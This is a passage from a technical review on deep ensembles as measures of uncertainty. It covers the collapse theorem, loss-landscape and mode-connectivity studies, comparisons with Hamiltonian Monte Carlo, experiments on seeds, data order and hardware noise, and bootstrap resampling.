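Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also depend on what happens next. When a chatbot can't tell what a user means, the uncertainty is irreducible given the conversation so far, but a follow-up question could remove it. Kirchhof and colleagues would keep both terms, as long as anyone using them states exactly which uncertainty they mean and what task the estimate is for. For a deep ensemble, the three-way split partly meets this requirement, because it separates a gap that a larger dataset would fill from one that it would not.

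### How training can remove the disagreement

An ensemble could represent the noisy example correctly if half its members predicted 0.1 at $X=1$ and half predicted 0.9. Their mutual information would then be the correct 0.368 nats. Young's collapse theorem gives conditions under which training eliminates this split.

The argument concerns meta-trained networks, which are trained on many versions of a problem. A new coin toss sets $J$ in each version. The network receives a dataset from $X=0$, predicts a label at $X=1$, and is then trained on the actual label. The argument has five steps.

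1. The best prediction is a hedge. The dataset doesn't reveal $J$, and across versions the label is 1 half the time. A prediction of 0.5 has an expected log loss of 0.693. A prediction of 0.9 has an expected loss of 1.204, because the penalty when the label is 0 outweighs the gain when it is 1.
2. No other prediction does as well. Log loss is a strictly proper scoring rule, so its expected value has a single minimum, here at 0.5.
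3. Every member learns the hedge. This step is an assumption: the networks can represent the best prediction, and with enough training every seed comes arbitrarily close to it.
4. The disagreement goes to zero. This holds for any number of members and for any bounded, continuous measure that is zero when they are identical, including variance and mutual information.
5. The epistemic uncertainty stays at 0.368 nats, because it depends on the problem and the available data, which training doesn't change.

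All members now predict 0.5, so the standard split gives an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.693 nats, when the true figure is 0.325. A calibration check would not expose the error, because across versions of the problem, events given a probability of 0.5 do happen half the time. 0.5 is also the best prediction anyone could make from the data.

Young tested the theorem on this problem with ensembles of eight small networks, each with 32 hidden units. Their input was 12 random bits that stood for the uninformative labels at $X=0$. After 10 training steps, the disagreement averaged 0.231 nats over 10 independently trained ensembles. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value, which was 0.368 throughout. The early figure came from the random starting weights, so it was closer to the true value only by coincidence.

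In this experiment, training moved uncertainty caused by missing knowledge into the aleatoric term. Less extreme mixing of the two kinds of uncertainty may be common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests by Mucsányi and colleagues of twelve methods, including deep ensembles. The aleatoric and epistemic estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they ranked inputs in nearly the same order. Correlation alone can't show that training caused this, because ambiguous inputs may also be the ones that networks learn worst.

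### Ensembles trained once on one dataset

The networks in the collapse experiment were trained on nearly eight million labels at $X=1$, each from a different version of the problem. Those labels were good evidence that the label there is 1 half the time, and only the value of $J$ in the version at hand was missing. An ordinary deep ensemble trains on a single dataset, which in the two-region problem contains no labels at $X=1$. The loss then doesn't depend on the predictions there, so there is no single best prediction for the members to converge to.

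Suppose instead that each member is a logistic model that computes the probability of a 1 by applying the logistic function to $b+wX$. Training at $X=0$ brings $b$ close to zero and never changes $w$, so disagreement at $X=1$ depends on the scale of the starting values of $w$, as in the linear model with more weights than data. If half the members start with $w=0.1$ and half with $w=-0.1$, their mutual information at $X=1$ is about 0.001 nats. Starting values of 2.2 and −2.2 happen to give the correct 0.368 nats.

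A penalty on large weights would remove this disagreement, as it does in the linear model, and every member would predict 0.5. Complete agreement therefore doesn't require meta-training. It can arise whenever the training procedure leads every member to the same function, even if the data are consistent with others.

The theorem applies most directly to meta-trained networks and to in-context predictors, which handle a new task from examples in their input without changing their weights. Even for these, Young assumes convergence only on average over the kinds of dataset used in training, so members could still disagree on an unfamiliar kind. For ordinary deep ensembles, experiments have to determine whether training leads all members to the same function, and results differ between types of network.

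*Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked items such as sensors along connected roads, converged to very similar functions when trained as members of an ensemble. In classification, their disagreement rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum possible value. They still agreed when the inputs shifted away from the training distribution and their errors grew. On one dataset, a Gaussian process that expressed much more epistemic uncertainty gave better probabilistic predictions, which suggests that the ensemble was missing some epistemic uncertainty there, although agreement alone would not prove it.

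For language models, *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite trend. It divides a member's avoidable loss into spread between members and loss that remains in the ensemble's prediction. For example, if the avoidable loss were 0.5 nats for a typical member and 0.3 for the ensemble, the spread would account for 40% of the member's avoidable loss. This share grew with scale, so these ensembles were not approaching complete agreement. But the share is an average over many inputs, and the members could still agree on a wrong prediction for some of them.

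### When complete agreement is correct

Agreement between members can be justified even when their weights are very different. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) analyses networks with one hidden layer of rectified linear units, trained with a penalty on squared weights. Swapping two hidden units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The two arrangements can't be distinguished even with infinite data, so the posterior over the weights never narrows to a single point.

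A network with more units than it needs has additional freedom, because several units can compute the same function as one. For example, a unit with incoming and outgoing weights of 2 contributes $4x$ to the output for a positive input $x$. Two units can replace it, one with both weights equal to 1.2 and the other with both equal to 1.6, since $1.44x+2.56x=4x$. The sum of squared weights is 8 either way, so the penalty is the same. There are infinitely many other ways to divide the unit, and Rügamer derives the distribution over them in the limit of infinite data.

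If the data determine the function, all these networks make identical predictions, so zero disagreement is the correct measure of uncertainty about the predictions. When the network has exactly as many units as it needs, a deep ensemble's limiting distribution has the same shape as the true posterior. Rügamer confirmed the pattern in simulations where a network with five hidden units defined the true function. As the sample grew from 64 to 16,384 examples, the predictions converged to the true function while the variance of the weights stayed roughly constant.

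The remaining uncertainty matters for methods that work on the weights directly. In continual learning, where a network learns tasks one after another, some methods protect the weights that seem important for earlier tasks. Rügamer found that variation between equivalent networks distorted these estimates of importance and made the updates too restrictive. This variation does not affect disagreement between predictions, which depends only on the functions that the members compute.

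## Loss-landscape studies of independently trained networks

Only experiments can show whether ordinary training leads every member to the same function, and the best-known experiments study the loss landscape. If a network had only two weights, each setting of them would be a point on a map, and the height of the ground there would be the training loss, the error on the training data. Training moves downhill from a random starting point. A real network's landscape has as many dimensions as the network has weights, often millions, and many low regions, called basins. Researchers call a well-trained setting of the weights a mode, the statistical term for a peak of a probability distribution, because low loss corresponds to high posterior probability and the bottom of a basin is therefore a peak of the posterior.

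### Distance between weights and difference between predictions

Two networks can be far apart on this map and still compute the same function, for example if they differ only in the order of their hidden units, as in Rügamer's analysis. In a small image network whose three layers have 16, 32 and 32 channels (a channel is a group of units that detect the same pattern across the image), reordering the channels within each layer gives more than $10^{84}$ settings of the weights that compute the same function. An ensemble of five such copies could occupy five distant basins but would have zero disagreement.

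We also have to compare two networks' predictions to find out whether they agree, because we can't tell from the angle between their weights. Two random lists of a million numbers, treated as directions in space, are usually within about a tenth of a degree of a right angle. We would therefore expect networks trained from two unrelated starting points to have nearly perpendicular weights, whether or not they agree.

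### Separate starts compared with samples around one solution

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) wrote the founding study, *Deep Ensembles*, to explain why ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds work so well. They trained three convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and repeated some of the experiments on CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (about a million photographs in 1,000 classes). Their basic measure was label disagreement, the fraction of test images for which two networks predict different classes.

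Checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in one training run, had similar weights and made similar predictions. Networks trained from separate starts had nearly perpendicular weights, and their predictions differed much more.

Fort and colleagues also tried to produce variety by sampling around a single trained network, as many approximate Bayesian methods do. They took steps in random directions, switched off random units (dropout), and drew new weights from two kinds of normal distribution fitted to the last part of the training run. Some of these samples had weights far from the original network's, but their predictions remained close to the original predictions.

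Raw label disagreement makes inaccurate networks look diverse, because networks that make many errors have more opportunities to make different ones. Fort and colleagues therefore divided it by the error rate:

$$\text{diversity}=\frac{\text{fraction of images labelled differently}}{1-\text{accuracy}}.$$

Two networks with 90% accuracy that disagree on 10% of images score 1. If their errors were unrelated and there were ten classes, they would disagree on

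$$0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9+0.1^2\times\tfrac{8}{9}\approx 0.189$$

of the images and score 1.89. The first two terms cover images that only one network gets right, and the third covers images that both get wrong in different ways.

In plots of diversity against accuracy, networks sampled around one solution became more diverse only as they became less accurate. Independently trained networks were more diverse at a given accuracy, and their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks. But they were still less diverse than networks with unrelated errors would be, so they share mistakes more often than they would by chance. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all members of an ensemble share.

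The advantage of separate starts grew when Fort and colleagues corrupted the test images, for example with blur or noise. They also gave networks trained on CIFAR-10 pictures of house numbers from a dataset called SVHN. For each method they took five networks and measured the divergence of their predicted probabilities from the average prediction:

| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
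|---|---|
| Separate starts | 0.384 |
| Random steps around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with correlated weights | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution with independent weights | 0.034 |

Training networks from separate starting points produced about 2.5 times as much divergence as the next best method. However, CIFAR-10 contains only animals and vehicles, so no class is correct for a house number, and there is no true uncertainty to compare with 0.384.

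Networks that perform almost equally well on familiar images can differ in how well they detect unfamiliar ones. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained five networks of the same architecture on ImageNet with different seeds, and their accuracies ranged from 74.25% to 74.46%. But one method for detecting unfamiliar images, when set to accept 95% of familiar images, wrongly accepted between 46.58% and 84.70% of the unfamiliar ones across five seeds.

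### Low-loss paths between solutions

Independently trained networks at first appear to occupy isolated basins. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024) averaged the weights of five CIFAR-10 networks in random proportions. The original networks had a mean accuracy of 93%, and the resulting networks were about 72 percentage points less accurate. A straight line between two solutions therefore usually crosses a region of high loss.

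A curved path between two trained networks can avoid the loss barrier on the straight line between them. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) recounts that researchers expected high barriers between solutions until work published in 2018 found simple paths along which the training loss stays close to zero. Fort and colleagues built such a path by taking points on the straight line and adjusting the weights at each point to lower the training loss. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along the path, but the predictions in the middle differed from those at both ends. Networks along the path therefore compute different functions that fit the data about equally well, and are not copies of one network with its neurons reordered.

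Later work supports the finding that low-loss paths connect independently trained networks, though these paths can be hard to find. *Paths and Ambient Spaces in Neural Loss Landscapes* (2025) discusses evidence that no loss barrier remains if the path is flexible enough. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) argues that earlier methods did not reliably connect independently trained networks, and introduces one that gives consistent results across seeds. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) studies these paths in generative models and in models that learn by comparing examples.

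These paths suggest that an ensemble's members are a few points from a large connected set of functions that fit the data. The functions that training finds depend on the starting weights and the training algorithm, neither of which is designed to choose functions in proportion to their plausibility.

### Whether an ensemble needs separate basins

The paths also raise the question of whether members must lie in separate basins to disagree usefully. Some researchers conjecture that independently trained wide networks would all lie in one basin if we reordered their units suitably. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that this would reduce the number of posterior modes and make the posterior easier to approximate. Lion and colleagues tested the idea by aligning the units of all five members. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the accuracy lost by averaging the weights from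 72 to 15 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, it reduced the drop in accuracy only from 68 to 41 points, so reordering didn't bring the members into one basin.

They also built ensembles that were in one basin from the start. They trained a single network for 40 epochs (passes through the data), made five copies, and trained each for another 150 epochs with a different data order. Averaging the weights of the finished copies did no harm, so they shared a basin. In a second version, each copy also learned to imitate a different member of an ordinary deep ensemble, a technique called distillation. As a control, they applied distillation to ordinary ensembles too. The results on CIFAR-100, with the gain from averaging computed from the two accuracies, were:

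| Ensemble of five networks | Average member accuracy | Ensemble accuracy | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate starts | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| One basin | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| One basin with distillation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |
| Separate starts with distillation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |

Lion and colleagues conclude that a single basin contains enough variety to nearly match a deep ensemble, although they needed other basins to find it. Their accuracy results only weakly support the first claim. Distillation raised the one-basin ensemble's accuracy by 1.64 points but its members' average accuracy by 1.80, so better members account for the whole improvement. The gain from averaging, which depends on the members making different mistakes, remained less than half that of an ordinary deep ensemble. The pattern was the same on Tiny ImageNet,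 a smaller version of ImageNet.

Lion and colleagues argue that better members are not the full explanation, because distillation improved the members of ordinary ensembles just as much but raised ensemble accuracy by only 0.27 points. Their direct measurements of diversity were less favourable to a single basin, because copies that separated later made more similar predictions.

### Members as samples from several posterior modes

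Loss landscapes also provide the main argument for treating deep ensembles as Bayesian. A Bayesian prediction averages over every setting of the network's weights, in proportion to each setting's posterior probability. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) argues that when we can train only a few networks, one from a new basin adds more to this average than a second one from the same basin, which computes nearly the same function. A deep ensemble may therefore approximate the Bayesian average better than a method that describes one basin in detail.

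Wilson and Izmailov tested this on a one-dimensional curve, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to closely approximate the true posterior. HMC simulates a particle that slides across the loss landscape and receives random pushes. If the simulation runs long enough, the particle's recorded positions become draws from the posterior. They compared 200 combined HMC runs with an ensemble of 50 networks. The ensemble's uncertainty between clusters of data was similar to HMC's, and its predictions moved closer to the posterior's as the ensemble grew. A standard approximation based on one basin was far too confident between the clusters, and drawing more samples from it barely helped.

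Wilson and Izmailov say that an average prediction can be accurate without samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it. But using the members' spread to measure posterior uncertainty does require a faithful approximation. Suppose one basin holds 90% of the posterior probability and its networks predict 0 at some input, while another holds 10% and its networks predict 1. The posterior variance is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. If random starts reach the two basins equally often, the ensemble's variance will be 0.25, almost three times too large. The ensemble also leaves out any variation within each basin, which biases its variance downward.

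Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues (2025), in *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles*, added an estimate of that missing variation to each member of ensembles of up to 20 networks, using four datasets of images, text and molecules. This improved small ensembles. But with ten or more members, ordinary ensembles generally predicted familiar data better, and the added variation helped only slightly in detecting unfamiliar inputs. The estimates were crude, so the experiment doesn't show that the true variation within basins is unimportant. Still, good predictions are weak evidence that an ensemble has the right spread. Similarly, McAfee and Barnes note that even ensemble methods with theoretical guarantees of convergence don't outperform ordinary ensembles.

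Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, go further than Wilson and Izmailov and prove that a deep ensemble performs exact Bayesian averaging if its prior can be learned from the data. If the prior contains only networks that fit the training data equally well, updating on the data doesn't change their relative probabilities, so the posterior is identical to the prior. If the ensemble members all achieve the best possible fit, we can treat the ensemble as both the prior and the posterior.

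This theorem doesn't help us interpret the size of the disagreement. Any collection of best-fitting networks satisfies it, including five copies of one such network, which agree on every input. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem gives no way to tell which of the infinitely many possible priors would produce the best uncertainty estimates.

### The comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

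Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues ran the most demanding test of the Bayesian interpretation in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021). They ran HMC on a 20-layer network with 40,960 images from CIFAR-10. Their three runs produced 720 samples and required as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training.

They then compared the average HMC prediction with those of cheaper methods, including a deep ensemble of 50 networks. One measure was how often the two methods chose the same class. The other was total variation, the share of probability that would have to move between classes to turn one prediction into the other. The table also gives results on corrupted images:

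| Method compared with HMC | Same class | Total variation | Same class, corrupted images | Total variation, corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC (one run against the other two) | 94.01% | 0.074 | 86.00% | 0.133 |
| Best approximate sampling method | 92.67% | 0.099 | 80.93% | 0.194 |
| Deep ensemble | 91.52% | 0.115 | 79.29% | 0.220 |
| One-basin approximation | 88.75% | 0.136 | 75.47% | 0.245 |
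| Single network | 85.48% | 0.190 | 72.01% | 0.334 |

The deep ensemble was closer to HMC than a standard single-basin Bayesian method was, which supports Wilson and Izmailov's argument. But it was noticeably further from HMC than a separate HMC run was, particularly on corrupted images, and it was more confident than HMC. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) found that adding random noise such as dropout to the members brought ensembles closer to the posterior in several settings.

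Both measures compare average predictions, so they don't test disagreement among the members. Two ensembles can make the same average prediction even if only one of them has members that disagree. To test disagreement, we would have to compare the spread of the members' predictions with the spread of the HMC samples' predictions at each input.

On CIFAR-10, about 91% of the class probabilities varied nearly as much within a single HMC run as across several runs together. A single run is very unlikely to jump between isolated basins, so Izmailov and colleagues infer that connected regions of the posterior contain many different functions. Posterior samples could therefore disagree even when they come from the same connected region.

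HMC is an imperfect reference, however. Its runs did not fully explore the space of weights, and Jordahn and colleagues note that other researchers have questioned whether the runs covered the true posterior. Even a perfectly computed posterior may be a poor guide if the prior or the model is unsuitable. On corrupted images, HMC was closer to the posterior than the deep ensemble but less accurate, at 70.91% compared with 76.99%.

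### Disagreement and the amount of missing data

The review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) still attributes the success of deep ensembles to their members reaching separate basins. This can explain why the members disagree and why averaging them helps, but it doesn't imply that they disagree in proportion to how much the data leave undetermined.

Lion and colleagues trained all their one-basin ensembles for a given task on the same images, but the amount of disagreement depended on when the copies separated. As with the two scalings of infinitely wide networks, these amounts can't all be correct measures of epistemic uncertainty, and the loss landscape doesn't show which one is.

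Training networks separately doesn't guarantee substantial disagreement either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* reports that averaging graph neural networks that had converged to nearly the same function improved the log loss by less than 3% on shifted inputs.

Wilson and Izmailov argue that a deep ensemble's members should converge on a single explanation as data accumulate, just as the posterior does. Disagreement would then fall as it should, but it might do so too quickly or too slowly. To check the rate, an experiment would have to vary the amount of relevant data, keep the training procedure fixed, and compare the disagreement with a known uncertainty. Fort and colleagues varied the architecture, the dataset and the severity of image corruption, but not the number of training examples. Varying corruption is a poor substitute because heavy blur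 makes an image unfamiliar, which adds epistemic uncertainty, and also removes information from it, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. The correct increase in disagreement is therefore unknown.

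## Experiments that change only the initialization, the data order or the hardware noise

The members of an ordinary deep ensemble differ in every random choice at once, so the spread of their predictions doesn't show which choice matters. In the theory of very wide networks, only the members' starting functions matter, so members with the same starting weights should agree almost everywhere. Several groups have tested this prediction by keeping the dataset fixed and varying one source of randomness at a time, and it was badly wrong for most of the networks they tried.

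### One source of randomness at a time

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, gave separate seeds to the initialization, the data order and data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images). To test one of these sources of randomness, they trained 100 networks that differed only in that seed. They also isolated hardware noise, which has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off. This noise arises because a graphics processor adds numbers in a varying order, which slightly changes how the sum is rounded. In one test, it changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%.

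Their main network had 14 layers and classified 90% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They compared networks by label disagreement, by the correlation between their class scores, by the accuracy gained from averaging two of them, and by the similarity of their hidden layers. All four measures were nearly the same for every source. Two of them are shown here, along with a much smaller change described below:

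| What differed between runs | Label disagreement | Gain from averaging two networks |
|---|---|---|
| Initialization | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| Data order | 10.6% | 1.81 points |
| Data augmentation | 10.7% | 1.83 points |
| Hardware noise | 10.5% | 1.76 points |
| All four | 10.7% | 1.82 points |
| One bit of one starting weight | 10.6% | 1.82 points |

Each of the four sources alone produces nearly as much disagreement as all four together, so they don't each contribute a separate share. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports something similar for language models with 300 million weights. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both initialization and data order varied, 0.0076 with initialization alone and 0.0072 with data order alone. Each figure comes from only five runs, but varying either source alone also gave most of the benefit of ensembling.

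### Changing a single weight

For the last row of the table, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in the starting network to the next number that the computer can represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. The two runs were otherwise identical. In one example, the two networks' accuracies differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data and by more than 10 points after three. Both finished at about 90% accuracy, but pairs of networks trained this way disagreed on 10.6% of test images, almost as many as pairs in which every source of randomness differed.

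Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, repeated the experiment by multiplying one random starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the altered and unaltered networks disagreed on 5.14% of CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. In short training runs, the small change had less time to grow and produced 7.0–7.5% disagreement, compared with about 8.5% for different seeds.

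The exact formulas for wide networks cannot explain these results. In the wide limit, a trained member's prediction depends linearly on its starting function, so changing the tenth decimal place of one weight would change the prediction too little to notice. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that members disagree because their starting weights are separate draws from a prior, since two starting points that differ by one bit are practically the same draw.

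### When copies of a network stop separating

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, asked how long this sensitivity lasts. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, copied it at a chosen moment, nudged one copy and trained both with identical data order and augmentation. They then looked for a loss barrier on the straight line between the two sets of weights. At the start of training, a nudge 0.01% the size of the starting weights reliably produced a large barrier, and so did changing a single weight by less than hardware noise would. The same nudges produced much smaller barriers when applied 0.5% of the way through training (about 125 steps out of 25,000). By the halfway point, only nudges about 10% the size of the starting weights produced any barrier.

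Reordering the hidden units didn't lower the barriers, so the copies probably hadn't learned the same function with their units in a different order. Their internal representations also differed more when the nudge was earlier or larger. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start each reduced the sensitivity, but even together they didn't remove it.

Real training adds new noise at every step, so copies can drift further apart than they do after a single nudge. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained each with its own data order and augmentation. They called the network stable at step $k$ if the error rose by less than two percentage points along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. A small network for handwritten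 digits was stable from the start. For larger networks copied at the start, the error along the line rose to the level of random guessing. Two CIFAR-10 networks became stable after 1.5% and 3% of training, and two ImageNet networks after 16% and 20%.

From that point on, the copies end in the same basin, but they don't necessarily make the same predictions. Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that the two copies classified differently. For complete networks, this number stayed roughly constant whichever step they copied from, though in some settings it fell gradually at the latest steps. Summers and Dinneen similarly held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 epochs and then let one source of randomness vary. The spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when that source varied from the beginning.

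How much disagreement remains after a late split seems to depend on the task. On CIFAR-10, Lion and colleagues' one-basin ensembles, which also come from a late split, reached 94.17% accuracy, close to the 94.43% of a deep ensemble. On Tiny ImageNet, they reached 59.83%, compared with 62.85% for a deep ensemble. For a hard task, then, some of the useful variety among members depends on what happens early in training.

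### Where the source still matters

Not every experiment finds the sources interchangeable. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) trained a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting, and measured label disagreement on an ordinary processor and on a graphics processor:

| What the runs shared | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| Data order only | 7.87% | 7.73% |
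| Initialization only | 5.74% | 5.85% |
| Both | 0% | 3.7% |

Disagreement on the ordinary processor was 7.96% with nothing shared. Sharing the data order therefore made almost no difference, while sharing the initialization removed over a quarter of the disagreement. Hardware noise alone, in the bottom right cell, produced less than half the full amount. This contradicts the results of Summers and Dinneen, and nobody has fully explained why. Training length may be part of the reason. Jordan found that after one epoch, varying one source produced 25–40% less variance in accuracy than varying all of them, but after 32 epochs or more, it produced about the same variance.

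The effect of a one-bit change also depends on the model. In Summers and Dinneen's linear model, it produced no disagreement because the loss has a single lowest point and every run converges toward it. In a small network for handwritten digits, it produced 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% when everything varied.

Image generators are a stronger counterexample. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained several hundred of them and scored each by how closely the statistics of its images matched those of real photographs. The standard deviation of this score was 0.438 when all seeds varied, 0.294 when only initialization varied and 0.221 when only data order varied. With every seed fixed, hardware noise still made the final weights differ between runs by 5–6% of their size, but the standard deviation of the score was only 0.047. At least on this measure, training did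 not amplify hardware noise into the full variety between runs. The generators may still have differed in the image they produced from a given input, because the score describes a whole set of images.

### How much of the difference between runs is real

If some networks were worse than others, that would partly explain why they disagree on one image in twenty. Jordan tested for such differences in quality with 60,000 runs of a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.149 percentage points. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half of the test images were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half, so most of their advantage on the first half was luck.

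Jordan's explanation is that the runs make nearly independent errors. Suppose each test image is a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with a fixed probability whenever someone trains a network. If the coins are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy on 10,000 images should be 0.145 points. The small excess in the measured figure reflects real differences in quality, which would also show up on new images. They have a standard deviation of about

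$$\sqrt{0.149^2-0.145^2}\approx 0.03 \text{ points},$$

and Jordan's more exact estimate is 0.033. Real differences therefore account for about 5% of the variance in test accuracy. The members of such an ensemble are almost equally good, and they disagree because they get different images wrong.

The remaining variation follows from a form of calibration that Jiang and colleagues discovered. If the votes of independently trained networks are calibrated, then 30% of the images that 30% of the networks label "cat" are cats. In a problem with two classes, when a share $q$ of the networks votes for the first class on an image, two randomly chosen networks disagree with probability $2q(1-q)$. Calibration means that the first class is correct for a share $q$ of such images, so a randomly chosen network is wrong with probability $q(1-q)+(1-q)q=2q(1-q)$. Averaged over all images, disagreement therefore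 equals the error rate, and the same holds for more than two classes. Jordan proves that with two classes and $n$ test images, the variance of test accuracy is then about the error rate divided by $2n$. This formula fitted 511 two-class versions of CIFAR-10 very closely.

Summers and Dinneen's figures allow a rough check of the equality:

| Network and dataset | Error rate | Label disagreement |
|---|---|---|
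| 14 layers, CIFAR-10 | 10.0% | 10.7% |
| 18 layers, CIFAR-10 | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| 18 layers, ImageNet | 28.1% | 20.7% |

The rate at which two networks disagree is close to their error rate on CIFAR-10 but well below it on ImageNet, where they agree with each other on 79.3% of images but are right on only 71.9%.

Even perfect calibration wouldn't make disagreement a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The argument depends only on how often each answer is correct, so it applies equally to images that are hard because the networks have seen too few like them and images whose labels are partly random. Counting labels also ignores how far apart the members' probabilities are. Two members that give a class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 choose different labels, although their mutual information is only 0.0002 nats. If they give it 0.51 and 0.99, they choose the same label, but their mutual information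 is 0.19 nats.

### The argument from instability and the reply to it

If changing one bit in one weight can produce nearly all the disagreement, then the source of randomness that an experiment varies only triggers it. The amount of disagreement depends on how strongly training amplifies small differences, which in turn depends on the architecture, the learning rate and the length of training. It isn't obvious why this amplification should measure epistemic uncertainty.

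*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) slightly perturbed checkpoints from a language model's training run and continued training for 1,000 steps. The original and perturbed models differed in their top prediction 27% of the time when they started from a sensitive checkpoint, and 1–1.5% of the time when they started from an insensitive one. The perturbation barely affected the validation loss, so the disagreement between two models with nearly the same loss can depend heavily on when in training the perturbation happened.

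However, instability may explain why members disagree without determining at which inputs they disagree. In the earlier example of a linear model with two weights, the single training point fixed $w_1$ at 3 and left $w_2$ free. Suppose training were so chaotic that two starts differing by one bit ended with unrelated values of $w_2$. The members would still agree at the training input, because the data fix $w_1$, and they would still disagree wherever the prediction depends on $w_2$. The disagreement would correctly show what the data leave undetermined, but its size would be arbitrary, as it was when it depended on the scale of the starting weights.

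Experiments on unfamiliar inputs support this reply. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied. The standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but 0.179 on photographs of objects in unusual settings and 0.257 on sketches. The seed hardly affects accuracy on the kind of image a network was trained on, but has a much larger effect on other kinds. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) similarly reports that initialization and data order did not affect accuracy on familiar data, but both changed accuracy on unfamiliar data, and by similar amounts.

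These are differences in accuracy over whole datasets, so they show that the seed determines something the training data didn't, but not that disagreement correctly measures epistemic uncertainty at any particular input. Another of Jordan's comparisons suggests that disagreement can miss much of that uncertainty. Removing 80% of the CIFAR-10 training images lowered the networks' average accuracy to about 87.5%, and so did keeping all the images but removing data augmentation. Averaging many networks raised accuracy to 89.8% in the first case and 91.2% in the second. The networks trained on a fifth of the images therefore shared more of their mistakes, even though they had less data. The comparison isn't decisive, because augmentation also supplies knowledge, such as that a mirror image of a cat is still a cat, and removing it makes the predictions depend more on the seed. But in the networks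 that lacked data, about 10 of the 12.5 points of error remained after averaging.

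## Experiments comparing bootstrap resampling with random initialization

When ensemble members differ only in their random seed, they all train on the same sample of data, with the same gaps and noisy labels. Bootstrap resampling gives each member a different sample, but it usually makes deep networks' predictions worse, and researchers disagree about whether it improves the uncertainty estimates.

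### Why the bootstrap works for small models

Suppose a statistician averages 100 measurements from a population with variance 4. Across new samples, the average would have a variance of 4/100, or 0.04. The averages of bootstrap resamples have a variance equal to the sample's variance divided by 100, so a sample variance of 4.2 gives 0.042. The only error comes from using the sample in place of the population, and it shrinks as the sample grows.

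This reasoning holds when there are many observations for each parameter. According to the review in *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026), resampling whole examples in linear regression gives correct results in large samples if the number of parameters is fixed or grows slowly enough compared with the number of examples. El Karoui and Purdom (2016), in *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?*, studied regressions with fewer parameters than examples, but not far fewer. Resampling whole examples made the confidence intervals much too wide, while resampling the regression's errors made them too narrow.

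Deep networks often have more weights than training examples, so these guarantees don't cover them. Jain and Bates prove that the bootstrap estimate of mutual information approaches the Bayesian value as the amount of data grows. But their proof assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that the data determine its parameters uniquely. They concede that both assumptions are doubtful for deep networks.

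### What each member loses

The 63% share of distinct examples in a resample comes from a short calculation. Each of the $N$ independent draws misses a particular example with probability $1-1/N$, so they all miss it with probability

$$\left(1-\frac1N\right)^N=e^{N\ln(1-1/N)}\approx e^{-1}\approx 0.368,$$

because $\ln(1-1/N)$ is close to $-1/N$ when $N$ is large. A resample of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images therefore contains 63.2% of them, or about 31,600. About 18% of the original images appear twice, and 8% appear three or more times.

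Five bootstrap resamples together include almost every training image, since the chance that all five miss a given image is $0.368^5$, or about 0.7%. But each network trains on only part of the dataset, and averaging five weaker networks may not make up for that.

Jain and Bates give each example a random positive weight in the training loss, so that every member trains on every example. These weights vary about as much as the counts in an ordinary bootstrap resample.

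### Regions without data

Bootstrap resampling can't add data in a region where the original dataset has none, so no member trains on data there. Disagreement in that region must come from randomness in training or from differences in how the members generalize from the data they have.

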